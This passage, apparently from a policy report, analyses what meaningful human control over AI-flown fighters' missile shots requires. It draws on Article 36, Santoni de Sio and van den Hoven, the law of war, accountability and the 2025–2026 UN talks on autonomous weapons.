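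Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, favours updating the definitions over replacing them. For fighters, the Pentagon might only need to state that target selection by software never counts as selection by an operator, and that the review covers the whole chain from sensor to missile. Under either this change or the CSIS definition, an aircraft whose pilot approves the agent's cue would still count as semi-autonomous, however little the pilot knew about the target.

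## What would make human control of a missile shot meaningful?

Under the US directive, a pilot who approves every cue without checking the target still counts as having selected it. Supporters of "meaningful human control" want a standard that such a pilot would fail. The phrase comes from a British argument about drones, and governments have debated versions of it at the UN for more than a decade.

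### From a British campaign to the UN

In March 2013, the defence minister Lord Astor told Parliament that weapons systems would "always be under human control". A month later, Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) compared this promise with a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note. The note described an uncrewed aircraft that finds targets and reports them to a supervisor, who decides whether to attack. It added that letting the aircraft fire by itself would be "only a small technical step", and would be lawful if the control system applied the law of war properly.

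Article 36 asked the government to commit to "meaningful human control over individual attacks", and set out three minimum requirements:

- the operator and the planners have enough information about the target area, the reason for suggesting this target, and the weapon's likely effects
- a human operator starts the attack with a positive action
- the people who assess the information and carry out the attack answer for the outcome.

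The group accepts that one attack may cover several targets, but argues that control stops being meaningful when a weapon makes several attacks that each need fresh thought. Setting limits on the mission is not enough, because people would set them even for a fully autonomous weapon. Article 36 (2015) later added that control must be more than "a person pressing a button when instructed by a computer". A pilot who fires on an agent's cue without checking anything closely fits that description.

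Christof Heyns, a UN human rights investigator, told the Human Rights Council in 2013 that people should keep "meaningful control over weapons of war". According to IBTimes UK's *UK Stance on Autonomous Killer Robots is 'Meaningless' says Campaign Group*, Britain was the only one of 26 countries to consider existing law sufficient.

*Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, a paper from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), warned that people were shortening "meaningful human control over individual attacks" to "meaningful human control". This left it unclear whether they meant control over the weapon, its critical functions or each attack. The distinction makes a big difference for a fighter, because a commander can control its mission without knowing about a particular missile shot.

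### Two conditions for control

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to turn the phrase "meaningful human control" into requirements that engineers could design for. They started from a philosophical theory that people are responsible for an action only if it comes from a way of deciding that responds to reasons and is their own. A severe phobia can stop someone from responding to reasons, and brainwashing can lead someone to respond to reasons that are not their own. They extended the theory to people and machines acting together.

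Their "tracking" condition is that the whole system, including its operators, must respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts. One can check this by asking what would have happened if things had been different. For a missile shot, this means:

- if the target were hostile and there were good reason to attack it, the shot would go ahead
- if the target were an airliner, or the commander had changed their mind, the shot would not go ahead.

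Identifying the actual target correctly is therefore not enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mention an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but was detecting snow, so it would have mistaken a husky in snow for a wolf. A fighter's software could similarly identify targets correctly until it encountered a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder, like the Tornado in 2003.

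Their "tracing" condition requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and what its effects might be. That person must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible. They do not have to be in control at the last moment. A drunk driver, for example, may be unable to avoid a crash but is still responsible for it because they chose to drink and drive.

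An attack can meet both conditions and still be wrong. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon to break the law may have full control over the weapon, which is why the commander is guilty.

### A pilot who fires on cue

The two conditions give different results for the four ways of arranging a shot.

| Arrangement | Does the shot respond to the right reasons? | Is it traceable to someone who understands it and answers for it? |
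|---|---|---|
| The AI advises and the pilot fires | Yes, if the pilot would notice and refuse a bad cue | Yes, if the pilot knows how cues go wrong and accepts responsibility |
| The AI asks and a person approves | Yes, if the approver can see enough to refuse a bad request | Yes, on the same terms, unless each person assumes another has checked |
| The AI fires within limits set in advance | Yes, if the limits and the software exclude bad targets even when the facts change | Yes, if the commander understands the software and accepts responsibility |
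| The AI fires with no human permission | Only if the designers built in every reason that matters | Doubtful, since nobody accepted responsibility for using force there |

Suppose a pilot is busy directing two other aircraft when a cue appears, and fires at once. The target is an enemy, so nothing goes wrong. But the pilot would have fired just as quickly at a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. Although a human fired at a lawful target, the decision did not depend on the right reasons, such as whether the aircraft was an enemy.

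The shot may also not be traceable to a suitable person. The pilot expects to take the blame for a mistake, but nobody has told the pilot that the agent's cues are less reliable near busy air routes. The engineers know this but assume that the pilot checks every target. Nobody both understands the weakness and feels responsible for its effects, so the arrangement fails to make human control meaningful even though it keeps a human in the loop.

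Part of the remedy comes before the flight. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss airliners' collision-avoidance systems, which pilots normally defer to in an emergency. They argue that pilots should check beforehand whether such a system will let them do their duty, and that designers should make this check possible. For a fighter pilot, this could mean practising with false cues until they know when the agent tends to be wrong.

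### A commander who sets limits beforehand

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe two opposing views on whether a person has to decide close to the moment of attack. Peter Asaro and others insist that a person must start each attack at nearly the time it happens. Roorda thinks commanders can keep control by following NATO's normal targeting procedures, even if no operator takes part in the attack.

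Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that control can come earlier, but doubt that following a procedure is enough. A commander would have to know how the weapon performs in the surroundings where it is used, whether civilians might be present, whether staff could switch it off, and whether the enemy could tamper with it. They doubt that commanders could judge all this properly without better training.

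In a hypothetical case with tight limits, a radar aircraft follows four enemy bombers from their base to an area of sea closed to civilian flights. A commander permits two uncrewed fighters to attack those four bombers, in that area, for the next ten minutes. The software must hold fire if it loses track of a bomber or an unknown aircraft comes within 20 kilometres of the target. The commander has seen how the software performed in trials with friendly and civilian aircraft, and accepts responsibility for using it.

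This arrangement might well meet both conditions, although nobody presses a button when the missiles launch. The commander has better evidence about the targets than the hurried pilot did, and the software would stop if some of the important facts changed. Closing the airspace also helps a lot. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven similarly suggest giving self-driving cars separate lanes so that they never encounter cyclists.

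The weakness of a time-limited attack order is that the software can't detect every change that should end the attack. If the two sides agree a ceasefire five minutes into a ten-minute order and the enemy is jamming the radio link, the fighters will keep attacking for another five minutes. A shorter time limit reduces this risk but does not remove it.

### The law of war in the air

The law of war gives attackers three main duties. They must direct attacks only at military targets (distinction). They must not attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage (proportionality). They must also take care to verify the target, limit harm to civilians and call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful (precautions). The main modern text is Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977. The United States has not joined it, but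 customary law binds all countries to similar rules.

Distinguishing lawful targets from civilians is often easier in the air than on the ground. An enemy fighter is a lawful target, and there are usually few civilians near it. The British doctrine note of 2011, as quoted by Article 36, described some autonomous attacks as "probably achievable now" where targets were easy to distinguish and there was little clutter. Closed airspace over the sea meets these conditions much better than a city does.

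Proportionality is harder to automate. If a missile has a 1% chance of hitting an airliner carrying 200 people instead of its target, the expected loss is two lives. That might be excessive for shooting down a reconnaissance drone but acceptable for stopping a bomber on its way to a city. The law gives no formula for weighing lives against military advantage. Article 36 therefore argues that the comparison needs a person's moral judgement and cannot be left to software testing.

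DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, expects that AI could sometimes weigh such factors faster and more accurately than people. He still wants a human involved because a lawful attack can be a bad choice. In his example, an autonomous drone lawfully kills a group of fighters and some civilians nearby. A person might have waited until the group had moved one block further, where no civilians would have been near it. A similar case in the air is a bomber that is flying over a town but will soon be over open water. Engineers could program a drone to wait whenever waiting would do little harm, so his argument is more convincing for situations that nobody foresaw.

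Airliners are the most serious hard case. An airliner that has strayed off its route and lost its radio can look hostile on a radar display. A human reviewer helps only if they know something the software doesn't, such as the airliner's flight plan or a report from air traffic control.

Damaged fighters are not a strong argument for preferring human judgement at long range. A damaged fighter is still a military aircraft and may still be able to shoot, so pilots have generally been free to keep attacking it. They must stop if the crew clearly surrenders, but surrender is difficult to signal in flight, and neither a human pilot nor an AI would see the signal from 40 kilometres away.

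The rule for people who bail out is much clearer. Nobody may attack them while they are parachuting from an aircraft in distress, even if they will land among their own forces and fly again. The rule does not protect paratroopers. A radar-guided missile is unlikely to chase a parachute, but an agent using a gun at close range might hit the crew while destroying the aircraft they had just left. The Cove mentions Australian research on "minimally-just autonomy", which would teach weapons to recognise protected objects and signs of surrender. That safeguard could be more useful in these cases than a pilot who has a second to react.

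### Who answers for a wrong shot

*Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) defines responsibility gaps as situations in which no moral agent is responsible. If the hurried pilot's missile had hit an airliner, there might have been such a gap, because the pilot did not understand the agent's weakness and the engineers who did had left the decision to the pilot.

The usual reply is that commanders stay liable whatever software they use. The Cove cites the doctrine of command responsibility in Articles 86 and 87 of Additional Protocol I, which require commanders to prevent and punish violations by their subordinates. Commanders may be liable if they knew, or had enough information to know, that a violation was coming. According to the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026), the UN's draft rules also recognise that nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine.

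This reply works for compensation, since a country can pay for the harm its forces cause without anybody proving a crime. It is weaker on punishment, because command responsibility is about subordinates who break the law, and software cannot commit a crime. A commander who sensibly relied on good test results may not have known or suspected that anything would go wrong. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that punishing people who lacked real control can be unfair and hard to uphold in court.

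DiNapoli would divide responsibility according to the cause of the error. For a missile shot, a commander would answer for limits that were too broad, and the designers and testers for software that mistook an airliner for a bomber. If nobody had told the commander about a known weakness, the people in charge of training might answer for it. This is sensible, but DiNapoli acknowledges that it may be hard to apply and would require good records. He also assumes that the country had ensured meaningful control, but the gap in responsibility appears when it had not.

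Operators can be blamed for accidents that a system's design helped cause. In 2017, the US destroyer John S. McCain collided with an oil tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. As DiNapoli recounts, the Navy blamed the crew and charged the captain with homicide. Safety investigators found that the design of the ship's touch-screen steering system had made the crew's mistakes more likely, but nobody who developed or introduced it is known to have faced consequences. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls an operator in this position a "moral crumple zone", because the person absorbs the blame as a car's front end absorbs a crash. A pilot in an AI-flown fighter could easily become one too.

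### One pilot and several wingmen

Uncrewed wingmen make it harder to give each shot enough attention. In *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement*, Enemark accepts that a pilot flying nearby has some advantages over an operator on another continent. The radio link is harder to jam, and data arrives up to a few seconds sooner, which leaves more time to stop a mistaken attack.

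Human control of a missile shot is meaningful only if someone can override the AI before it does harm, and a pilot may be unable to do so even when there is time. A pilot who receives a list of targets in the middle of a fight may not notice that one is a civilian aircraft. Information overload also encourages people to trust the AI more than they should. Frank Kendall, as Air Force Secretary, imagined up to five drones for each crewed jet. A pilot who had to approve shots from all five at about the same time could not check each target carefully.

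Enemark rejects the idea of using a brain-computer interface to speed up the pilot. A pilot whose brain received data directly from the AI might stop distinguishing its conclusions from their own. An enemy might also kill a captured pilot for fear that an implant could still summon a drone. He prefers to require drones that people can control without such devices.

This is a strong argument against asking one pilot to approve several late requests. It is weaker if the pilot picks the targets early, one at a time, and the drones only carry out the attacks. It also implies that air forces should base the number of drones per pilot on how many shots the pilot can check, which may allow fewer drones than the pilot can direct.

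### Is the phrase too vague to test?

DiNapoli wants the Pentagon to adopt meaningful human control as its standard for AI in targeting. He considers control meaningful if a person "maintains the ability to understand and shape" the system's outcomes. People can exercise this control while designing and testing the system, operating it, or supervising it, and less control at one stage calls for more at another. By this reasoning, a thoroughly tested agent flying over an empty sea would need less supervision than one that had just received a software update.

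He argues that the United States already does most of this, so adopting the phrase would require little change and would let the country influence what it comes to mean. He answers the objection that humans are too slow to control AI by saying that a conductor does not have to play every instrument. The comparison is weaker for a missile shot because a launch cannot be taken back, while an orchestra can recover from a wrong note.

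DiNapoli's proposal also illustrates the complaint that "meaningful human control" is too vague. Article 36, which coined the phrase, wanted a human to start each attack, but DiNapoli would sometimes accept careful testing instead. The phrase could therefore be used to allow much of what Article 36 wanted to forbid.

*Key elements of meaningful human control* (Moyes, 2016), written for Article 36, includes predictable technology, accurate information, accountability and the chance to intervene in time among its elements. DiNapoli compares this list with three others, and only the one from the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, omits the ability to intervene. A literal requirement to be able to intervene until impact would rule out an ordinary AMRAAM, which finishes its attack without the pilot. Supporters presumably mean intervention before launch, but they would have to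 specify that in the requirement.

DiNapoli replies that law often relies on vague standards, such as "all feasible precautions" in war or the "reasonable person" in injury claims, and that these become clearer with practice. That is true, but courts publish their reasons when they decide injury claims, while air forces keep most details of missile shots secret. Practice would therefore clarify what counts as meaningful human control much more slowly.

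Testers can remove at least part of the vagueness by using false cues to check whether a shot depends on the right reasons. Suppose an air force wanted to be 95% confident that pilots accept fewer than 1% of false cues. If the trials were independent, the pilots would have to refuse about 300 in a row, since 0.99 to the power of 299 is just under 0.05. That many trials would be expensive but feasible in a simulator. Whoever writes the standard would still have to decide whether 1% is good enough.

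### Where governments stand

Governments use several similar phrases, and none of them specifies what a pilot must do before firing.

| Country or group | Wording |
|---|---|
| United Kingdom | "appropriate human oversight", and elsewhere "meaningful human control" through "context-appropriate human involvement" |
| NATO | "appropriate levels of judgment and care", with clear human responsibility |
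| 42 countries, in September 2025 | "meaningful human control" |
| Draft UN text | "context-appropriate human judgment and control" |

Britain's position has shifted somewhat since 2013. Article 36's *UK government* reports that Britain later said a working definition of "human control" was "an essential first step" for the 2017 UN talks. But the term "context-appropriate" leaves Britain free to require approval for each shot in one situation and only limits set in advance in another.

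Sweden and Turkey belong to NATO, so its principle is a loose guide to their policy. It would fit both the Gripen pilot who received a cue and a Kizilelma working within limits set before take-off. China's 2018 position paper for the UN talks took a narrower approach, describing lethal autonomous weapons as, among other things, impossible to stop once started. An AI-flown fighter with a working abort command would fall outside that description. Australia, whose MQ-28 fired a missile in 2025, has not chosen a standard in its published doctrine and did not join the 42 countries, according to The Cove.

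The UN talks have taken place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 members. Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025) reports that delegates were still debating what "context-appropriate human judgment and control" meant in September 2025. By December they had provisionally agreed on a description of a lethal autonomous weapon system, which GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) gives as a combination of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. This would cover a fighter that can find and attack anything hostile in an area, but not one that can only point out targets to its pilot.

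The draft changed again in 2026. In January, Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) objected that the draft no longer required countries to make the weapons' effects predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to the people responsible. Similar wording was back by August, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026). The August draft would also ban using such weapons where people cannot anticipate and limit their effects as the law requires. The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, according to a United Nations transcript.

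On 21 November 2026, the treaty's members agreed in Geneva to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that they did not commit to binding rules, and that a proposal by seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, to launch negotiations failed. The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026) reports that about 100 countries had wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Decisions require consensus, so any of these three could also block a binding text in 2028. ThePrint reported in March that Russia and the United States argue that existing law is enough.

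The most important open issue for AI-flown fighters is whether people can sometimes exercise control indirectly, before the system selects and engages a target. The chair of the talks raised this question, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. If the final rules allow indirect control, a commander's order covering an area might be enough. Otherwise, a person would have to approve each target before the aircraft could fire.

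## Should an AI be allowed to fire without asking?

An air force needs the freedom to launch on a commander's earlier order only if waiting for consent would put it at a disadvantage. Frank Kendall, then Air Force Secretary, argued in December 2023 that it would. "If the human is in the loop, you will lose," he told a defence forum, according to the U.S. Air Force's *DAF leaders emphasize adapting AI for warfighting success*. He added that people could supervise the AI but would lose if they tried to intervene.

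A supervisor who can stop the AI only by losing the fight will rarely stop it, and is in practice close to being out of the loop. Defense One's *Humans must be accountable for AI in war, Air Force secretary says* (2023) reports that Kendall nevertheless said people would answer for how AI is used, and that he dismissed the picture of a "rogue robot" shooting everything in sight.

Kendall's argument was about speed. Supporters of autonomous firing also argue that an enemy can jam the link to a distant operator, and that one person cannot approve every shot by a large force.

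### What a ten-second delay costs

Some of the evidence about speed has little to do with firing. SETA cites AI tools that drew up battle plans about 400 times faster than people, but planning an attack is a different task from judging a target. SETA also quotes an Air Force general who said a human would still have to check that such plans were viable.

For a rough calculation, suppose two identical jets fly straight at each other at 300 metres per second each, with missiles that average 1,000 metres per second. The AI in one jet fires as soon as it can, while the AI in the other waits ten seconds for a pilot to consent.

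| Distance at the first shot | First missile arrives | Slower side fires | Slower side's missile arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 km | After 31 seconds | After 10 seconds | After 36 seconds |
| 3 km | After 2 seconds | Too late | Never |

At 40 kilometres, both sides can fire. The missile from the side that fires second arrives only about five seconds after the other, because the jets have closed 6 kilometres by the time it is launched and it has less distance to cover. Five seconds could still decide the fight, since the side that shoots first can also turn away first. But a pilot who approved the target before it came into range would lose no time.

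Kendall's warning therefore applies much better to dogfights and defence against incoming missiles than to long-range combat. Nobody seems to have published results from a contest between fighters that wait for human consent to fire and fighters that don't, so this arithmetic can't be checked against a win rate.

### Jammed links and large forces

Michael Horowitz, who co-wrote the survey on recognising aircraft, worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote Directive 3000.09. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), he argues that the US military may have to fight in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications, and that the war in Ukraine has shown how easily electronic warfare disrupts remotely piloted aircraft.

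On 2 December 2026 the defence company Patria and the AI lab NestAI showed SWARMR, a Finnish swarm of scout and attack drones whose single operator approves every engagement. The drones keep coordinating with each other if the link to the ground drops, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Patria's SWARMR Is a Software Bet, Not an Airframe* (2026). Together, these features suggest that a jammed swarm could keep flying but would have to hold its fire.

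Jamming is a reason not to rely on a distant operator, but a much weaker reason not to rely on a pilot nearby or aboard the firing aircraft, so it does not show that the machine should decide. Engineers are also trying to make long-distance links more robust. General Atomics' *GA-ASI and USAF Demonstrate Autonomy at USAF Exercise* (2026) describes a large exercise in February 2026 in which the company and the Air Force flew an MQ-20 drone using a data link through low-orbit satellites and a tablet interface for pilots. A network of many satellites gives a signal more than one path, though an enemy can still try to jam it near the aircraft.

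It is harder to answer the argument that one person may not be able to make decisions fast enough for many aircraft. Janes reports that Applied Intuition UK tested a swarm of eight vehicles in April 2026. In a real operation, AI would control the swarm, while people would decide on any lethal force. If all eight vehicles needed a decision at the same time and one person spent 15 seconds on each, the last decision would come after two minutes. Two jets flying towards each other from 60 kilometres apart would have met by then.

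An air force could add operators, have them approve targets earlier, or send fewer armed drones at a time. Each option costs money or reduces combat power, and none works if very many unexpected targets appear at once. In that situation, the air force can either hold fire or let the drones fire within limits.

### If the enemy lets its machines fire

Kendall also worried about less scrupulous opponents. In an interview for Breaking Defense's *When AI makes a fatal mistake, who's to blame?* (2024), he predicted that they "won't be bothered by this at all" and would relax their constraints further as the fighting got harder.

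Other countries may well let their aircraft fire without asking, but that would be evidence of what they are willing to risk, not of what wins. They might do it because they care less about civilian deaths, or because their data links are poor. Kendall himself expected such countries to accept collateral damage and "inappropriate engagements". Some of those would be attacks on their own side's aircraft, like those by Patriot crews in 2003, and would do military as well as moral harm.

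A cautious air force could develop an autonomous firing mode, test it against its own tactics that require human consent, and keep it locked unless it proved clearly better. This would guard against being caught unprepared by an adversary, though the lock might be only a software setting.

### When the AI chooses better than a person

By July 2026 Kendall had left office and gone further. He said that once AI is better than a person at deciding whom to kill, "let the AI do it", provided that people have good reason to be confident in it. Military Times (2026) reports that he wanted the machine to start out better than a human at their best, and pointed out that it would never be afraid or tired. He also wanted simulations to record whether operators' interventions had been necessary. *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations* (Stassis, 2026) reports that he considered simulations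 and exercises essential for building trust.

An AI that fires without asking should be compared with the same AI supervised by a person who can refuse its shots, not just with a person working alone. Suppose the AI misidentifies 1% of its targets and a person working alone misidentifies 2%. If a person reviewing the AI's choices catches half of its mistakes, only 0.5% of the targets are misidentified and still approved. The comparison should also count the good shots lost to delay and wrongful refusals.

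Kendall is right if the reviewer approves everything, because the review then adds only delay. His case therefore depends on how many bad shots people catch, which his proposed simulations and the false-cue tests could measure.

His examples don't settle the question. One was a soldier on a firing range deciding whether to shoot at pop-up targets, but whoever built the range had already determined the right answers. The other was his 2024 flight in the AI-flown F-16. Whenever the jet reached its minimum height of 10,000 feet, the AI pulled it up and resumed the manoeuvre. This impressed him, but it showed skill at flying rather than judgment about when to fire.

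### Judgement before take-off

Horowitz defends autonomous firing on different grounds. He argues that a person has already made the decision that matters when a commander authorises the use of force and sends the weapon out. He gives several examples:

- a Phalanx gun, in service since 1980, that its operator switches to automatic when there are too many threats to handle
- a future missile that a person launches, and that then finds a target with its own AI seeker
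- a second-generation CCA that a commander sends to attack enemy bombers, and that launches at them once it has identified them.

The future missile would pick its own target, so it is less like an AMRAAM with a smarter seeker than Horowitz suggests. The CCA is even less like an AMRAAM, because it could patrol for hours and fire several missiles. The commander is responsible in all three cases, but knows less about what a missile will hit with the future missile than with the AMRAAM, and least with the CCA.

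He would also drop the terms "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop". He argues that they imply continuous oversight, which even ordinary missiles lack, and that they confuse a commander's decision to use force with an operator's decision to fire. Some people in the Pentagon believed that autonomous weapons were prohibited, and he says this belief has held back their development. He also corrects an unnamed senior Air Force official for speaking of "meaningful human control", a phrase the US government opposes. Kendall had used that phrase to Breaking Defense the year before.

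Horowitz is right that terms like "in the loop" mislead people, but his replacement, "human judgment", is as open to interpretation as it is in the directive. It would be clearer to state what the person knew about the target and how long before the launch they knew it.

His rule of thumb about surroundings is more helpful. The "cleaner" the battlefield, the easier it is to imagine an autonomous weapon working well. He therefore expects more success against ships and aircraft than against individual people, and considers an autonomous tank one of the hardest cases. This favours fighters over most other weapons. However, TechSpot reports that Horowitz has also said it is difficult to verify that military AI models behave reliably.

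### Wrong targets and captured software

In the clearest recent case of a machine reported to have chosen its own target in war, the target was on the ground. On 6 July 2026, a small Russian drone flew towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, hit a wall and killed three civilians. Ukrainian investigators believe they can prove that AI chose the final target, according to *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (Tu.no, 2026), which relays a New York Times report. *The AI drone that killed on its own* (Staples, 2026) adds that the investigators found no antenna for an operator's link, and that the drone had been aiming for propane tanks.

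The claim comes from one side in the war, though the missing antenna is fairly strong physical evidence for it. The incident is weaker evidence about misidentification, because the drone apparently recognised the tanks and then missed them. A remotely piloted drone can also miss, but nobody could have called off this drone's attack.

The software that investigators recovered from the wreckage may matter more for air combat. Katola (2026), in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*, reports that the drone's object-recognition software was unencrypted and still readable. An enemy with such software can test thousands of shapes against it, find ones that fool it, and build decoys. Decoys can fool human pilots too, but an enemy can't test them on a pilot in the same way.

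Unfamiliar conditions can cause errors without any enemy effort. Scaleout, a Swedish company that makes AI for drones, acknowledges in its *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026) that camouflage, arctic surroundings and new kinds of target will make its recognition models less accurate over time. The models had trouble with heavy fog in the company's own test. Scaleout's answer is to update the models often. Its chief executive, Andreas Hellander, warns in Uppsala University's *Uppsala innovation in cyber security to help NATO* (2025) that without updates, critical systems may lose their relevance when people need them most.

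But an update changes the software that the testers approved. Nexithon Technologies therefore doubts SWARMR's value unless its makers can certify new versions quickly. An air force might have to choose between an old model that no longer fits the battlefield and a new one that has been tested much less.

### The same error in every aircraft

Scaleout's system can push a new model to a whole swarm without manual work. The War Zone has reported a trial by AUKUS, the defence partnership of Australia, Britain and the United States, in which swarms received targeting updates in flight. Such updates can spread either a correction or a mistake to every aircraft.

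Suppose ten fighters each meet one friendly aircraft, and each has a 2% chance of taking it for an enemy.

| How the errors arise | Average number of wrong shots | Chance that all ten are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Separately in each fighter | 0.2 | Practically zero |
| From one flaw that all ten share | 0.2 | 2% |

The second fleet could shoot down ten friendly aircraft within a minute, before anyone had learned from the first loss. The two fleets would still look equally safe in a test that measured only the average.

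People share mistakes as well. The Patriot crews had the same training and habit of trusting the system. But crews differ in ways that copies of a program do not, and one officer who has doubts and information from another source can refuse to fire. An air force could also keep part of its fleet on an older version of the software so that a single bad update could not affect every aircraft, though the aircraft on the older version would perform somewhat worse.

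### Patrols in peacetime

Fighters from rival countries often meet without fighting. SETA notes that critics fear accidental escalation if AI takes over combat decisions, but it cites no case or war game, and the argument is based mostly on reasoning about what could go wrong.

Suppose uncrewed fighters from two countries meet 20 times a day, each with orders to fire only if attacked, and the software on each side wrongly detects an attack once in 10,000 meetings. Over a year, there would be 14,600 opportunities for a false alarm and about a 77% chance of at least one wrong shot. If people on both sides caught nine out of ten false alarms, the chance would fall to about 14%.

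These figures are invented, but they show how an error rate that looks tiny in testing can become serious on routine patrols. The first wrong shot would be a real attack, so the other fighter's orders would allow it to fire back. Both governments might learn of the exchange only after it was over.

The military case for autonomous firing is weakest on peacetime patrols, where waiting for human approval would not lose a war and an uncrewed fighter that holds its fire risks no pilot. Kendall himself suggested that many Americans would rather be pulled over by a robot than by a police officer, because the robot can be programmed not to shoot at all. An air force could program its patrol aircraft the same way and accept losing one occasionally.

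### Permission with limits

Advance authorisation lies between approving every shot and approving none. Each kind of limit leaves something that can go wrong.

| Limit | Example | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Area | A closed corridor over the sea | An airliner or friendly aircraft strays in |
| Time | The next ten minutes | The situation changes within ten minutes |
| Target type | Enemy bombers only | The software takes something else for a bomber |
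| Self-defence | Fire only if attacked | A false alarm, or an enemy provokes a shot |

Software can reliably check the time and can usually check its position, though jamming may interfere with satellite navigation. When that happens, SWARMR switches to positioning by camera, which would be of little use over open water. Limits on target type and rules about self-defence require the software to interpret sensor data, so they can fail because of the misidentification they are meant to prevent.

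Limiting an AI to certain types of target works best when those targets have a distinctive signature. The Israeli Harpy, in service since the 1990s, can find and attack radar transmitters whose positions nobody knew at launch, according to InternetUA's *Без втручання людей* (2026). Software has much less information to identify an aircraft that appears as a dot on radar.

As with the exemptions in the US directive, a rule that lets an AI fire without asking only in self-defence is narrow if it covers only incoming missiles and much broader if it also covers the aircraft that might have fired them. An air force could even create a reason to use the rule by sending patrols close to an opponent.

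### Baykar's designated airspace

Baykar, the maker of Kizilelma, wants its aircraft eventually to patrol, intercept and decide when to launch missiles on their own. According to The Strategist, they would do this in designated airspace, possibly meaning free-fire zones, where anything in the air is an allowable target. Two prototypes flew autonomously in close formation on 27 December 2025, which the article presents as a step in that direction. It predicts that European countries will keep requiring human permission to fire, and that Kizilelma may appeal to buyers who are less strict about this.

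Designating an area doesn't make everything inside it a lawful target. An airliner that strays in is still civilian, and a damaged friendly fighter may enter the area by taking the wrong route home. The area limit therefore protects such aircraft only to the extent that other measures keep them out.

Suppose the software mistakes one harmless aircraft in a thousand for an enemy. If one stray aircraft enters a closed corridor while the order is valid, the risk of a wrongful attack is 0.1%. With about 41,000 friendly flights, as in the 2003 Iraq war, the same software would mistake about 41 of them for enemies if it examined each flight once. The permission might have the same wording in both cases. Baykar's plan could be reasonable or reckless depending on how much traffic there is, how long the order lasts, and whether someone can cancel it, and the phrase "designated airspace" doesn't specify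 any of these.

### A Swedish drone and its map

In January 2026, a small drone with Scaleout's AI aboard flew over a test range in Karlskoga, Sweden. It detected several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable, flew to it and dropped explosives, according to InternetUA. People had set the mission's limits and pressed a button to start it. Amir stresses in a September report that the drone relied on a map drawn by a human.

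Accounts differ on whether a human was supervising the drone. Scaleout describes a mission with no operator and no network connection, but InternetUA reports that the link stayed up throughout and that a pilot stood by without intervening. They also name different aircraft, so they may be describing separate flights at the same event. If the pilot had a working link and enough time to intervene, a human was on the loop. Without the link, the human would have been out of the loop, even with the same software and map.

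The drone chose its target using Scaleout's software, which scores each detected object and selects the one with the highest score. The people who set the scoring weights decide in advance what counts as valuable. But a ranking always has something at the top, even when nothing on the list should be attacked, so the order given to the drone also needs to set a minimum certainty below which it holds its fire.

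Pixel Magazine's *Start-up da NATO leva IA autónoma a drones de reconhecimento e ataque* (2026) reports that a screen in the company's demonstration showed an identification probability of 89% before automatic release. If that figure is accurate, about one such identification in nine is wrong. That error rate is harmless on a range where every object is a test target, but would be alarming near an airliner. Kendall called the required certainty a "gray space" in US policy. A commander who approves an area without knowing the certainty threshold leaves part of the decision to the engineer who set it.

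### When limits leave a person in control

One way to judge an advance authorisation is to ask what else would prevent a launch if the software misidentified an aircraft. For the four bombers over the closed sea, the empty airspace and the other limits in the order might do so. The commander chose those protections and knew which aircraft they were meant to leave open to attack, so the decision is a human one.

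If the order is to attack anything hostile across a busy region for a day, whether an aircraft is attacked depends only on how the software labels it, and the commander has approved whatever targets the software chooses. Such an order amounts to launch without authorisation, even if a general signed it.

How much Horowitz's CCA would decide for itself depends on its mission. It would be carrying out a commander's decision if it were sent after bombers that a radar aircraft had followed from their base. But it would be making most of the decision itself if it were sent to look for bombers anywhere in a war zone. A long patrol would make this worse, because the commander's information would be hours old by the last shot.

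Commanders could slow this drift by making every permission expire unless a person renews it after looking at the current situation. If jamming prevented the renewal, the aircraft would stop attacking. An enemy could exploit this by jamming the link and waiting, so the aircraft would miss some chances to fire. A commander unwilling to lose those chances could issue a longer permission, but would have to decide beforehand how many hours of unsupervised firing to accept.
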